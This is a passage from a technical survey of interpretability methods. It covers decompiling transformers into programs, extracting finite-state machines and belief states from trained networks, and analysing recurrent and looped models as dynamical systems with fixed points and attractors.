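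The rewriting starts from two variables, *token* and *pos*. At each position, *token* is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token is there, and *pos* marks the position in the same way. The residual stream begins as E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the model's embedding matrices. An attention score multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another, with the head's query and key matrices Q and K in between. Multiplying out the sums gives four terms:

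token–token, token–pos, pos–token and pos–pos

The matrix in the token–token term, EᵀQᵀKE, has one row and one column for each vocabulary token, so a person can read from it how strongly one token attends to another. The head's output then supplies new variables, such as the weighted average of the tokens it attended to, and the procedure repeats in the next layer.

The program grows very fast because each path through the network gets its own variable. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, once the MLPs are split by input, the number of variables rises tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000. Every head also needs a line for each pair of variables it can compare, which comes to 4 million lines per head at the last layer. The full translation has 16,201,616 lines.

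Huang and colleagues then shorten the program by causal pruning, a technique borrowed from circuit discovery. They put a gate on every connection and train the gates to close, with a penalty when the output moves away from the original model's. A closed gate replaces the variable carried by that connection with a learned constant. They prune whole connections between components first, then individual paths, then single terms of the attention scores, so they never have to write out the full program.

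Finally, they try to replace each remaining matrix or function with a primitive from a handwritten library, such as "attend to the same token" or "keep only the largest entry". In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections onto the output and 19% of the MLP operations. The other lines remain tables of numbers or plots of inputs and outputs that a person still has to interpret.

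Decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the original model at every scored position. Two of the published programs fell below that threshold, to 80% and 86%, after the primitives were inserted, but programs decompiled from other models trained on the same two tasks were above it.

### The programs they found

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each of 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), they looked for the model that generalised best to longer inputs.

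| | Tasks where a model generalised | Of these, decompiled | Tasks where none generalised | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The models failed on three algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The best parity model was 94% accurate on the training lengths and 63% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 bits, where guessing would give about 50%.

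The 16,201,616-line translation of a model trained to find the most frequent character shrank to three lines. They average the tokens seen so far and give the highest score to the token with the largest share, as in the "abcb" example. A one-layer model's translation shrank from 56 lines to the same three. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer models from different random starting weights. Pruning left seven different graphs, but all ten models yielded the same program. Because the program leaves out which head performs the computation, researchers can use it to see that networks with different wiring follow the same procedure.

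In another task, the model copies a list in which no number appears twice. At each position, the program first stores the token just before it. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just copied 23, the program finds the position whose stored token is 23 and outputs the token there, which is 6. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this in language models and named them induction heads.

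Huang and colleagues use this task to contrast programs with circuits. The pair "23, 6" could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit drawn position by position needs an edge from every position to the answer, and more edges for a longer list, while the program needs only one aggregate line. The two methods still have a lot in common, since the pruning step is a form of circuit discovery, but the program also describes what each surviving connection does in terms of tokens and positions.

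Some programs have length limits, however. The program recovered for even-length strings of a's checks whether the distance between the current position and the start marker is even. It uses an MLP that takes *pos* as input, and *pos* has one entry for each position up to the model's maximum length, so the program doesn't define an answer for longer inputs. Only programs that never use *pos* can, in principle, run on inputs of any length.

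Programs can also reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. One model learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. Partway through training, it matched the current symbol and the previous one with two selectors and added the results. By the end, an MLP combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable, and the model matched on that variable. Accuracy on long strings was above 99% at both points.

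### Matching brackets

Bracket matching is a standard test of whether a model can handle nested structure. The languages of correctly matched brackets are called Dyck languages, after the mathematician Walther von Dyck. In the version that gave the shortest program, *a* opens a bracket, *b* closes one, and at most four brackets can be open at once. At each step, the model has to predict every symbol that could come next. In slightly simplified notation, the program is:

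```
shares = aggregate(everything so far, token)
checks = element_wise(shares)
scores = project(checks, same symbol)
output = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line computes what share of the sequence so far consists of *a*, *b* and the start marker. The second line applies three tests, and the last two turn the results into a yes or no for each symbol:

- *a* can follow if the number of a's minus the number of b's is less than four times the number of start markers.
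- *b* can follow if there are more a's than b's.
- The string can end if the two numbers are equal.

| Read so far | a's, b's, start markers | Can *a* follow? | Can *b* follow? | Can it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 0, 1 | yes | no | yes |
| aab | 2, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| aaaa | 4, 0, 1 | no | yes | no |
| aaaabbbb | 4, 4, 1 | yes | no | yes |

Attention produces averages, so the network has each symbol's share of the sequence rather than its count. For "aab" preceded by a start marker, the shares are 2/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/4 for the marker. The tests still work because all the shares have the same denominator, and the marker appears once, so its share represents a count of one. The bracket model of Gao and colleagues, which checked only the size of an average, failed on long lists.

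The program also shows that the network doesn't check whether each bracket is opened before it is closed. Given "ba", which closes a bracket before opening one, the network would count equal numbers of a's and b's and allow the string to end. Training used only valid strings, so the network never had to detect this error.

This program has the simplest possible attention pattern, but other programs do not. The model for brackets of depth two gives a's and b's unequal weight, so its averages are not true shares, and extra lines later in the program compensate. It was still perfectly accurate up to length 150. Huang and colleagues connect this to a 2023 result by Wen, Li, Liu and Risteski, who proved that a transformer can solve bounded bracket matching even when one layer's attention pattern is nearly random, and found that ordinary training leads to very different patterns. Attention maps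 alone are therefore poor evidence for or against a program, and this applies to the side-by-side comparisons that Weiss and colleagues made in 2021. Decompilation is a stronger test because it follows each variable to the output.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues take a failed decompilation to mean that the model has no short program to extract. But decompilation would also fail if the model had a simple procedure that the method could not express. Their results contain evidence for both explanations.

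All 11 failures in the table happened because no version of the model with linear layer normalisation matched the original closely enough. Five of those models had generalised perfectly to the longest strings tested. One of the five handled brackets of depth three, while the models for depths two, four and twelve all decompiled into variants of the same counting algorithm. Depth three is unlikely to be the only one of these without a short program, so its network probably uses the division in layer normalisation. The translation has to keep *token* and *pos* in separate terms, and dividing by a number that depends on both mixes them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program for this reason.

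To support their reading, they restored the original layer normalisation and pruned the models that had failed. Most still needed a large share of their connections to match the original outputs, so layer normalisation was not the only obstacle. But a dense graph can carry out a simple rule, as the grid of shared neurons that computed nine ANDs did.

Whether a model can be decompiled also depends on the test inputs. A program has to match the model at lengths up to 150, which means reproducing its mistakes on strings where it no longer works. Huang and colleagues took six models that were at least 99% accurate on the training lengths but poor on the longest strings, and required a match only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled. For those three, the original failure reflected erratic behaviour on long inputs, and didn't show that they lacked a program for the lengths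 they had learned. Huang and colleagues respond, correctly, that such programs can't explain why the models break down on longer strings, but that is a separate question from whether the models learned a program for shorter ones.

The link between generalising and being decompiled is also weaker across random seeds than across tasks. In a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of ten models were successfully decompiled, although none generalised. In the task of copying strings without repeated pairs, all ten generalised, but only seven were successfully decompiled.

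The hardest case to interpret is the language of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP cannot express this language and decompilation failed, yet the trained model was perfectly accurate on strings up to length 150. The model may be using a shortcut that would fail on harder strings, and Huang and colleagues note that they did not design a test to check this. It may instead have a reliable method that C-RASP cannot express. The failed decompilation is compatible with both explanations. A successful decompilation is much more informative because it produces a program that researchers can run and compare with the network.

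### Rules inside a language model

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied, but they suggest that it might contain small programs for particular tasks. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, worked at a still smaller scale, looking in GPT-2 small for rules that describe when a single feature becomes active. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head and described its features in terms of features in the head's input.

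Each rule combines two scores. One measures how strongly a feature at the current token attends to a feature at an earlier token. The other measures whether the earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature. This yields three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when one token follows another at any distance, such as "If" and later "then".
- An absence rule suppresses it. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but less so if "twitter" has appeared.
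- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. Another feature tends to respond more strongly when "games" has appeared several times.

A skip-gram rule, like a line of RASP, applies wherever the two tokens occur. It also helps explain why a head attends to a token, which attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns do not explain.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. But the test was easy, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all. It left out weak and borderline activations, where a rule is most likely to be wrong.

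More than a quarter of first-layer features had absence rules. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and those texts are unlikely to contain the word that suppresses it. To confirm the effect, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of texts that activated a feature, and its activation fell further with each copy.

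The rules fit less well in later layers. In the first layer, each input feature corresponds to particular tokens, so a rule can refer directly to those tokens. After that, the inputs are the outputs of earlier rules and MLPs. Tracing a rule back to tokens then requires a chain of earlier rules that grows with depth, and the method can build that chain only by ignoring the MLPs.

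## What becomes visible when a network is treated as a finite-state machine?

Unlike a program over sequences, which works on every position at once, a finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and carries forward only its current state. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of them. To describe a network as a finite automaton, a researcher has to work out which differences between past inputs the network keeps and which it discards.

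### When two histories share a state

Two histories belong in the same state exactly when no continuation makes one valid and the other invalid. This rule comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. In this example, *a* and *b* again open and close brackets, but only one bracket can be open at a time. The valid strings are the empty string, ab, abab and so on. The table shows whether each history is valid as it stands and whether adding *b* makes it valid.

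| History | Add nothing | Add *b* |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | valid | invalid |
| a | invalid | valid |
| b | invalid | invalid |
| aa | invalid | invalid |
| ab | valid | invalid |
| aba | invalid | valid |

The rows show three patterns, so the smallest automaton has three states: no bracket open, one bracket open, and a dead state from which no continuation can produce a valid string. Both *a* and *aa* are invalid as they stand, and only the continuation *b* distinguishes them. If brackets could nest to any depth, *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and every longer run would each take a different number of *b*'s to complete. Each would then need its own state, so no finite automaton could recognize the language.

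### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

A recurrent network already has a state and an update rule, so early researchers only had to make the state discrete. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, review the methods of the 1990s and 2000s. Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, treated each box this created as a state, and recorded how the network moved between boxes. Others grouped the hidden vectors with a clustering algorithm. Both approaches fix the regions in advance. Regions that are too large mix histories the network distinguishes, but making them too small produces an enormous machine. With two intervals per unit, a network of 50 units has 2⁵⁰ boxes. When Weiss and colleagues tried this, they often got more than 60,000 states and no complete automaton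 after 1,000 seconds.

Their own method uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* fills in a table like the one above with the network's classifications of particular strings as valid or invalid, then proposes an automaton. Nobody can test the proposal on every string, so Weiss and colleagues keep a second, rougher automaton based on regions of the hidden space, starting with a single region. They step through the two automata in parallel until they find a string on which these conflict, then run the network on it to see which one is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise its table, and if the rougher one is wrong, they split a region. Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in how the network classifies strings, although the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the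 network.

The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven languages in a standard test set, each in under two seconds. It was more revealing when a network had learned a language other than the intended one. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but extraction soon showed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

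Researchers can also rewrite a transition table as code. For parity, the whole table becomes one line that sets the new state to the old state XOR the current bit. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) automates the process by converting recurrent networks into discrete state machines and then into programs. Code can be much shorter than a table, because a line such as "add 1 for each opening bracket" covers any number of states.

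### Watching a machine form during training

Researchers usually extract an automaton after training has finished, but in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extracted one after every pass through the training data. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to report the parity of the bits read so far, using every string of up to ten bits. They treated each string's hidden vector as a state and merged states whose vectors were closer together than a small cut-off.

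The machine started with a few states and random outputs, then grew into a complete tree with a separate branch for each training string, as if the network were memorising them. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. At that point the error fell on strings of every length at once, including strings of 10,000 bits.

Nothing in the training objective rewards a small machine, so van Rossem and Saxe built a simplified mathematical model of two nearby hidden vectors to explain the merging. If one vector already leads to the right answer, moving the other towards it also improves the second answer, because the output changes smoothly. In their model, the squared distance d² between the two vectors at the end of training is:

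d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

A is the squared starting distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations. B measures how much the correct answers for the two histories differ across the continuations in the training data. If the answers agree on every continuation, B is zero and the formula gives A or zero, whichever is larger. Two histories therefore merge only if they satisfy the Myhill–Nerode rule on the training data, the starting weights are small enough, and there is enough data.

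The experiments fit this account. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output. With too little data or large starting weights, the network kept the full tree and performed at chance on strings of 100 bits, but past a sharp boundary it became perfectly accurate. The average distance between hidden vectors grew throughout training, so overall shrinkage of the space can't explain the mergers. Many pairs that could have merged never did, and the final machine had far more than two states. Van Rossem and Saxe got the two-state parity machine only after combining the states that gave the same outputs for every continuation.

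They found no such pattern in the hidden vectors of a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction with remainders. Its attention patterns seemed to merge, but this is weak evidence because a much larger or smaller cut-off would have given either one state or the maximum number of states.

### Extracting a machine from a transformer

A transformer has no state that it updates from one symbol to the next. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) treated the activations just before the output as the state, so one forward pass replaces the whole sequence of transitions. They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols, then extracted Moore machines from them with an extended version of a method for recurrent networks.

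Researchers who extracted finite-state machines from transformers recovered the correct machine for most of the simple languages they tried. But they also recovered the two-state parity machine in two of three runs, even though the transformers trained on parity made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Near the end of 100-symbol strings, these transformers did no better than chance, and the extracted machines agreed with them only about half the time. The search for counterexamples had probably stopped at short strings, where the transformer and the two-state machine give the same answers. An extracted machine is therefore reliable only for the string lengths on which someone has compared it with the network.

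Extraction was more useful for explaining what training had left out. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, several learned machines without a dead state. For the language of strings made only of 1s, the transformer's accuracy near the end of the test strings was zero, yet the extracted machine matched its answers perfectly. Huang and colleagues' bracket program had the same gap and would let "ba" end, because the training data again contained only valid strings.

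### Belief states

In the automata so far, the string fixes the state. When a process involves chance, the string may leave several states possible. A hidden Markov model describes such a process: it moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each move. One simple example from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can only assign probabilities to the three stages. These probabilities are the belief state. If η is the current row of probabilities, the update after reading token x is:

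η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one. If the first bit is 1, it came either from the fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or from the random stage, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Rescaling these weights gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the process then moves on one stage.

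| Read so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either 10 or 101, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the next two bits can be 11 after 10 and not after 101, so a good predictor has to distinguish the two histories. This is the Myhill–Nerode rule applied to the probabilities of continuations instead of whether they are valid.

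Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such processes and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief state. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional residual stream and grew sharper during training. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

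For Mess3, one can calculate the beliefs from the next-token probabilities alone, so the fractal doesn't show whether the transformer stores anything beyond its next prediction. A second process, which emits two random bits and then their XOR, is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between points in the transformer matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31). Training did not have to produce this arrangement, since a transformer with hand-set weights can solve the same task without storing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs are present but did not test whether the transformer computes them with the update rule.

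Later work studied language models and more complex processes. In 2025, Dai and colleagues found that language models can predict the output of hidden Markov models from examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for belief states in six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, by giving them strings of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Linear readouts recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about beliefs than the next-token probabilities could account for.

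Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief encoded in the activations at the last ten positions. In later layers, the model's predictions shifted to those implied by the new belief, while a random belief had no such effect. However, a belief includes the next-token probabilities, so the change may have worked through those probabilities alone. They leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

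In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a steered teacher model wrote ordinary-looking prose while a hidden process moved it between eight states arranged in a ring, and a student model trained on that prose. The student's activations predicted the belief state better than those of a control model that had seen the same eight states, with an R² about 0.08 higher. The paper attributes this gap to the student having learned how each state limits which state can come next. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two processes that influence each other and recovered a separate belief about each, with an R² of at least 0.992. Separate beliefs matter for larger systems because a single machine covering both processes may need a state for every combination of their states.

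### Ground-truth tests of state abstractions

A belief can vary continuously, so finding one doesn't show that a network behaves like a machine with a few separate states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this stronger claim on networks for which the right answer was known. The paper was first posted in May 2026, and X later replaced its experiments and main results. In the current version, 15 two-layer transformers learned to predict sequences from processes with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The rule for moving between states was always the same, but the symbols revealed the current state clearly in the easy setting, less clearly in the medium one and barely in the hard one. Every model came close to the best possible predictions.

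X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and counted the transitions between clusters on new sequences. The table gives the divergence between the recovered and the true transition probabilities, where zero is a perfect match.

| Setting | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
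| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy setting, the untrained transformer resembled a four-state machine almost as well as the trained one did, because the symbols carry so much information about the state that even random weights preserve the pattern. Training made a clear difference only in the medium setting. In the hard setting, the clusters recovered nothing useful.

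Interventions gave similar results. X swapped activations between sequences and measured how much more the output changed when the swapped activations came from different clusters than when they came from the same one. The difference was 0.227 in the easy setting, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. The clusters therefore corresponded to differences in behaviour when the symbols were informative, even where training had not created them.

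A linear readout of beliefs also worked about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones, and using the last four tokens alone gave equal or better results. A high R² alone is therefore not evidence of learning, although this doesn't undermine the fractal found by Shai and colleagues, which sharpened during training. X's method also favors the state-machine description, because it starts with the true number of states and uses the true labels to match those states to clusters.

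### A map of Manhattan

Researchers can also test for a state machine using only a network's outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. The true state machine has a state for every combination of current intersection and destination, about 21 million states. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

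All three models did extremely well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their activations. But predicting legal turns is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without storing anything about the board.

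They therefore built two tests from the Myhill–Nerode rule. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test compares two different states using the shortest continuations that are legal from one but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model finds.

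| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished places very well, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently. The other two models did badly on both tests.

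Two routes to the same state allow the same continuations, so the compression test gives a pair zero if the model separates them even once. A model that had learned a good map but made occasional errors could therefore score badly. To examine this possibility, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed one street map from the random-walk model's routes and another from correct routes with errors added at the same rate. The second map looked much more like Manhattan. The model's map needed streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

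The missing structure also affected performance. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10% of turns, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of turns. They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games passed both tests and one trained on championship games failed them, although the two scored about equally on the usual measures.

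### Counting, parallel steps and the location of a state

Finite automata describe counting poorly. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on nested brackets, each counterexample led the L* algorithm to add one more level of nesting. The automata reached a depth of eight without expressing the rule that produces the next level. Huang and colleagues recovered a counting program for brackets of depth four. Changing one number in that program lets it handle depth twelve, while an automaton needs eight more states. Hidden Markov models have the same difficulty. Shai and colleagues note that generating matched brackets with no limit on depth requires an infinite chain of hidden states.

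A transition table may also misrepresent how a transformer computes. The table advances one symbol at a time, but a transformer can use parallel shortcuts to reach the correct final state without computing the states in between. An algebraic description explains these shortcuts better. Adriaensen and Maene's machines correctly describe many of their transformers' answers, but the machines' transitions need not correspond to any operation inside the network.

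A finite-state machine also doesn't show where the network holds its state. The tests on taxi routes use only the model's outputs, so they can't locate the faulty part. In the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe, many separate hidden vectors corresponded to a single state in the smallest machine. In the transformer trained on two random bits and their XOR, no single layer contained the full belief state, so a researcher who probed one layer at a time would have missed it. Shai and colleagues read it by joining the residual streams of all the layers.

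## What becomes visible when a network is treated as a dynamical system?

Unlike a finite-state machine, which is either in a given state or not, a dynamical system has a state that is a point in continuous space, so researchers can ask whether a small error grows or dies out. A rule moves the state at each step along a path called a trajectory. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and it is stable if nearby states move towards it. An attractor is a set of states that draws in trajectories from the region around it, and it can be a point, a line, a ring or a more complicated shape.

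### Finding fixed points

Take a recurrent network with a single unit, no input and the update h′ = tanh(2h). It has three fixed points:

| Fixed point | Slope of the update there | Effect on a small error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.958 | 0.17 | shrinks to about a sixth at each step |
| 0 | 2 | doubles at each step |
| +0.958 | 0.17 | shrinks to about a sixth at each step |

A state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, then settles near 0.958. If noise later lowers it to 0.90, the next two values are 0.947 and 0.956. The unit therefore stores the sign of its starting value and corrects errors in what it stores. The purely linear updates that Chung and colleagues studied can't do this.

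Real networks have hundreds of units, so researchers have to search for the fixed points numerically. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak showed how to interpret trained recurrent networks this way. The search starts from many states that the network visits and adjusts each one to minimise

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h) − h‖²

where F is the update with the input held constant. The value of q is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state changes slowly. The search also finds unstable points such as 0 in the example, which nobody would find by running the network, because the slightest error carries the state away.

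Near a fixed point h\*, a straight-line approximation describes the update:

F(h\* + δ) ≈ h\* + Jδ

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the effect of a small change in each unit on the next value of every unit. Its eigenvalues correspond to the slopes in the table. A displacement shrinks in directions where the eigenvalue is smaller than one in size and grows where it is larger. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the displacement rotate as well. The eigenvalues also show how long a network can retain information. An eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 has a time constant of 1/|ln λ| steps, which is the time a displacement takes to fall to about 37% of its size. The time constant is 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999.

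### Sentiment as a position on a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews. Plots of individual units looked disordered, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the trained networks' states. In untrained networks, the variation was spread over many more directions.

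The approximate fixed points found in each network, about 500 of them, lay along a nearly straight curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the network's state towards one end, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it. The curve was aligned with the output layer's readout direction, so the network's prediction depended on how far along the curve the state had moved.

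The eigenvalues showed that this running total could last for a whole review. For networks trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review had 175 words, so by its end the first word would keep about 84% of its effect along the slowest direction but only 17% along the other two.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested by intervention whether the line of fixed points attracts the network's state. They placed the network in states drawn at random from those it normally visits, then ran it without input. Within a few steps the state almost stopped moving, as it should if the line attracts it. The linear approximation predicted the next state with little error.

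That approximation adds together the effects of individual words, so it can't explain how "not" changes the meaning of "good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" affects only the next word and "not" affects the next four. The trained network again had a line of slow points with an eigenvalue close to one, but it also had faster-decaying directions that carried the modifiers' effects. With more than two classes, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N classes have attractors that form an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a triangle for three classes.

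An automaton extracted from a network whose activity lies along a line would have to divide that line into separate states, even though the network behaves almost the same way at neighbouring points.

### Motifs shared between tasks

Fixed points change when the input changes, which complicates the analysis of text, where a new word arrives at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used an input of zero, which was very close to the average word vector. Laboratory tasks from neuroscience avoid the problem because their inputs stay constant for a while and then switch. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* points out that researchers can find the fixed points for each phase of such a task separately.

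*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) studies how one network performs several tasks. In one task, the network receives a direction as input, retains it after the input disappears, and then responds in that direction. During the memory phase, the network's state lies on a ring of fixed points, with one position for each direction. The state returns to the ring if pushed off it but does not drift along it, so its position can store an angle.

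When the network has to respond, the input changes and a different ring of fixed points appears. To find out whether the two rings were related, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from its memory-phase value to its response-phase value in 20 steps and recomputed the fixed points at each step. The ring persisted and rotated from directions that don't affect the output to directions that do.

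Driscoll and colleagues then trained a network on this task and on one that requires a response in the opposite direction. While the signal was on, an unstable fixed point separated two stable ones. Changing the task shifted the unstable point slightly, so the state moved to a different side of it. After that, both tasks used the same ring. They call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs and found them in networks trained on 15 tasks. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. In networks whose units could only have positive values, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired particular computations, which is stronger evidence than a similarity between two plots.

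Even with reuse, different questions can have different attractors. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* found separate lines of fixed points for different questions about cause and effect, with the lines for questions about the same cause close together.

### What counts as time in a transformer

A recurrent network has one obvious clock, but a transformer has at least three:

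| Time | State | Rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | the residual streams at all token positions | different at every layer |
| Token positions in a given text | the activations at one layer, followed from token to token | the same network, but it also receives a new token and reads all earlier positions |
| Generated text | the whole context so far | the same network, which adds its own output to the context |

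Each choice of time step gives a different dynamical system, so a result about one need not hold for another. If time runs over layers, there is no fixed point in the strict sense, because layer 11 has different weights from layer 10 and can change a state that layer 10 left unchanged. If time runs over tokens, the activations at one position are not a complete state, because attention lets earlier positions affect what happens next. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) therefore compares language models to delay systems, whose next step depends on a window of past states.

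### Transformers that loop

Looped transformers fit the dynamical description much better, because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced one such model, Huginn, which starts from a random state and adds the encoded input again on every pass. How quickly Huginn converged depended on the text. It tended to reach the same result from different starting states, as one would expect of an attractor.

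*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) compared Huginn with three other looped models on mathematical word problems. Each model ran for 128 passes, and the paper measured how far the earlier states were from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a modified Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer inside the block reached its own fixed point. The state still changed within each pass, but it followed the same cycle every time, and the attention patterns repeated with it.

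Ouro is also the only one of the four that does not add the input again on each pass. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proved that without this step, almost every setting of the weights gives only isolated fixed points. These points are the same for every input, so the input can only affect which one the state approaches. Adding the input on each pass lets the fixed points depend on the input. But the missing step can't fully explain Ouro's drift, because Blayney and colleagues found in tests on untrained networks that Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers remained unstable even with the input added.

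They tested the effect of stability directly by training small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, controls how much of the old state carries over. Leaving out the nonlinear part, the update is:

new state = ρ × old state + input term

A difference between two states shrinks to a quarter of its size on each pass when ρ = 0.25, but never shrinks when ρ = 1. Training used an average of eight passes and at most 16. When Blayney and colleagues ran the models for longer, the one with ρ = 0.25 kept its attention patterns and accuracy at predicting text, while the state of the one with ρ = 1 kept growing, its attention patterns drifted and its predictions got worse. The models otherwise had almost the same design, so this is good causal evidence that stability lets a looped model run for longer than it did in training.

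*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that whether looped models should settle is still contested, and describes a practical test of whether a model has settled. Attention reads stored information about earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each pass. If the states have converged, the set from the last pass should be able to replace all the others. This replacement barely changes Huginn's accuracy on grade-school mathematics, but Ouro's collapses. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained for the paper with a fixed number of passes fell from 50.6% to 21.2%. Models trained with a varying number of passes tolerated the replacement much better.

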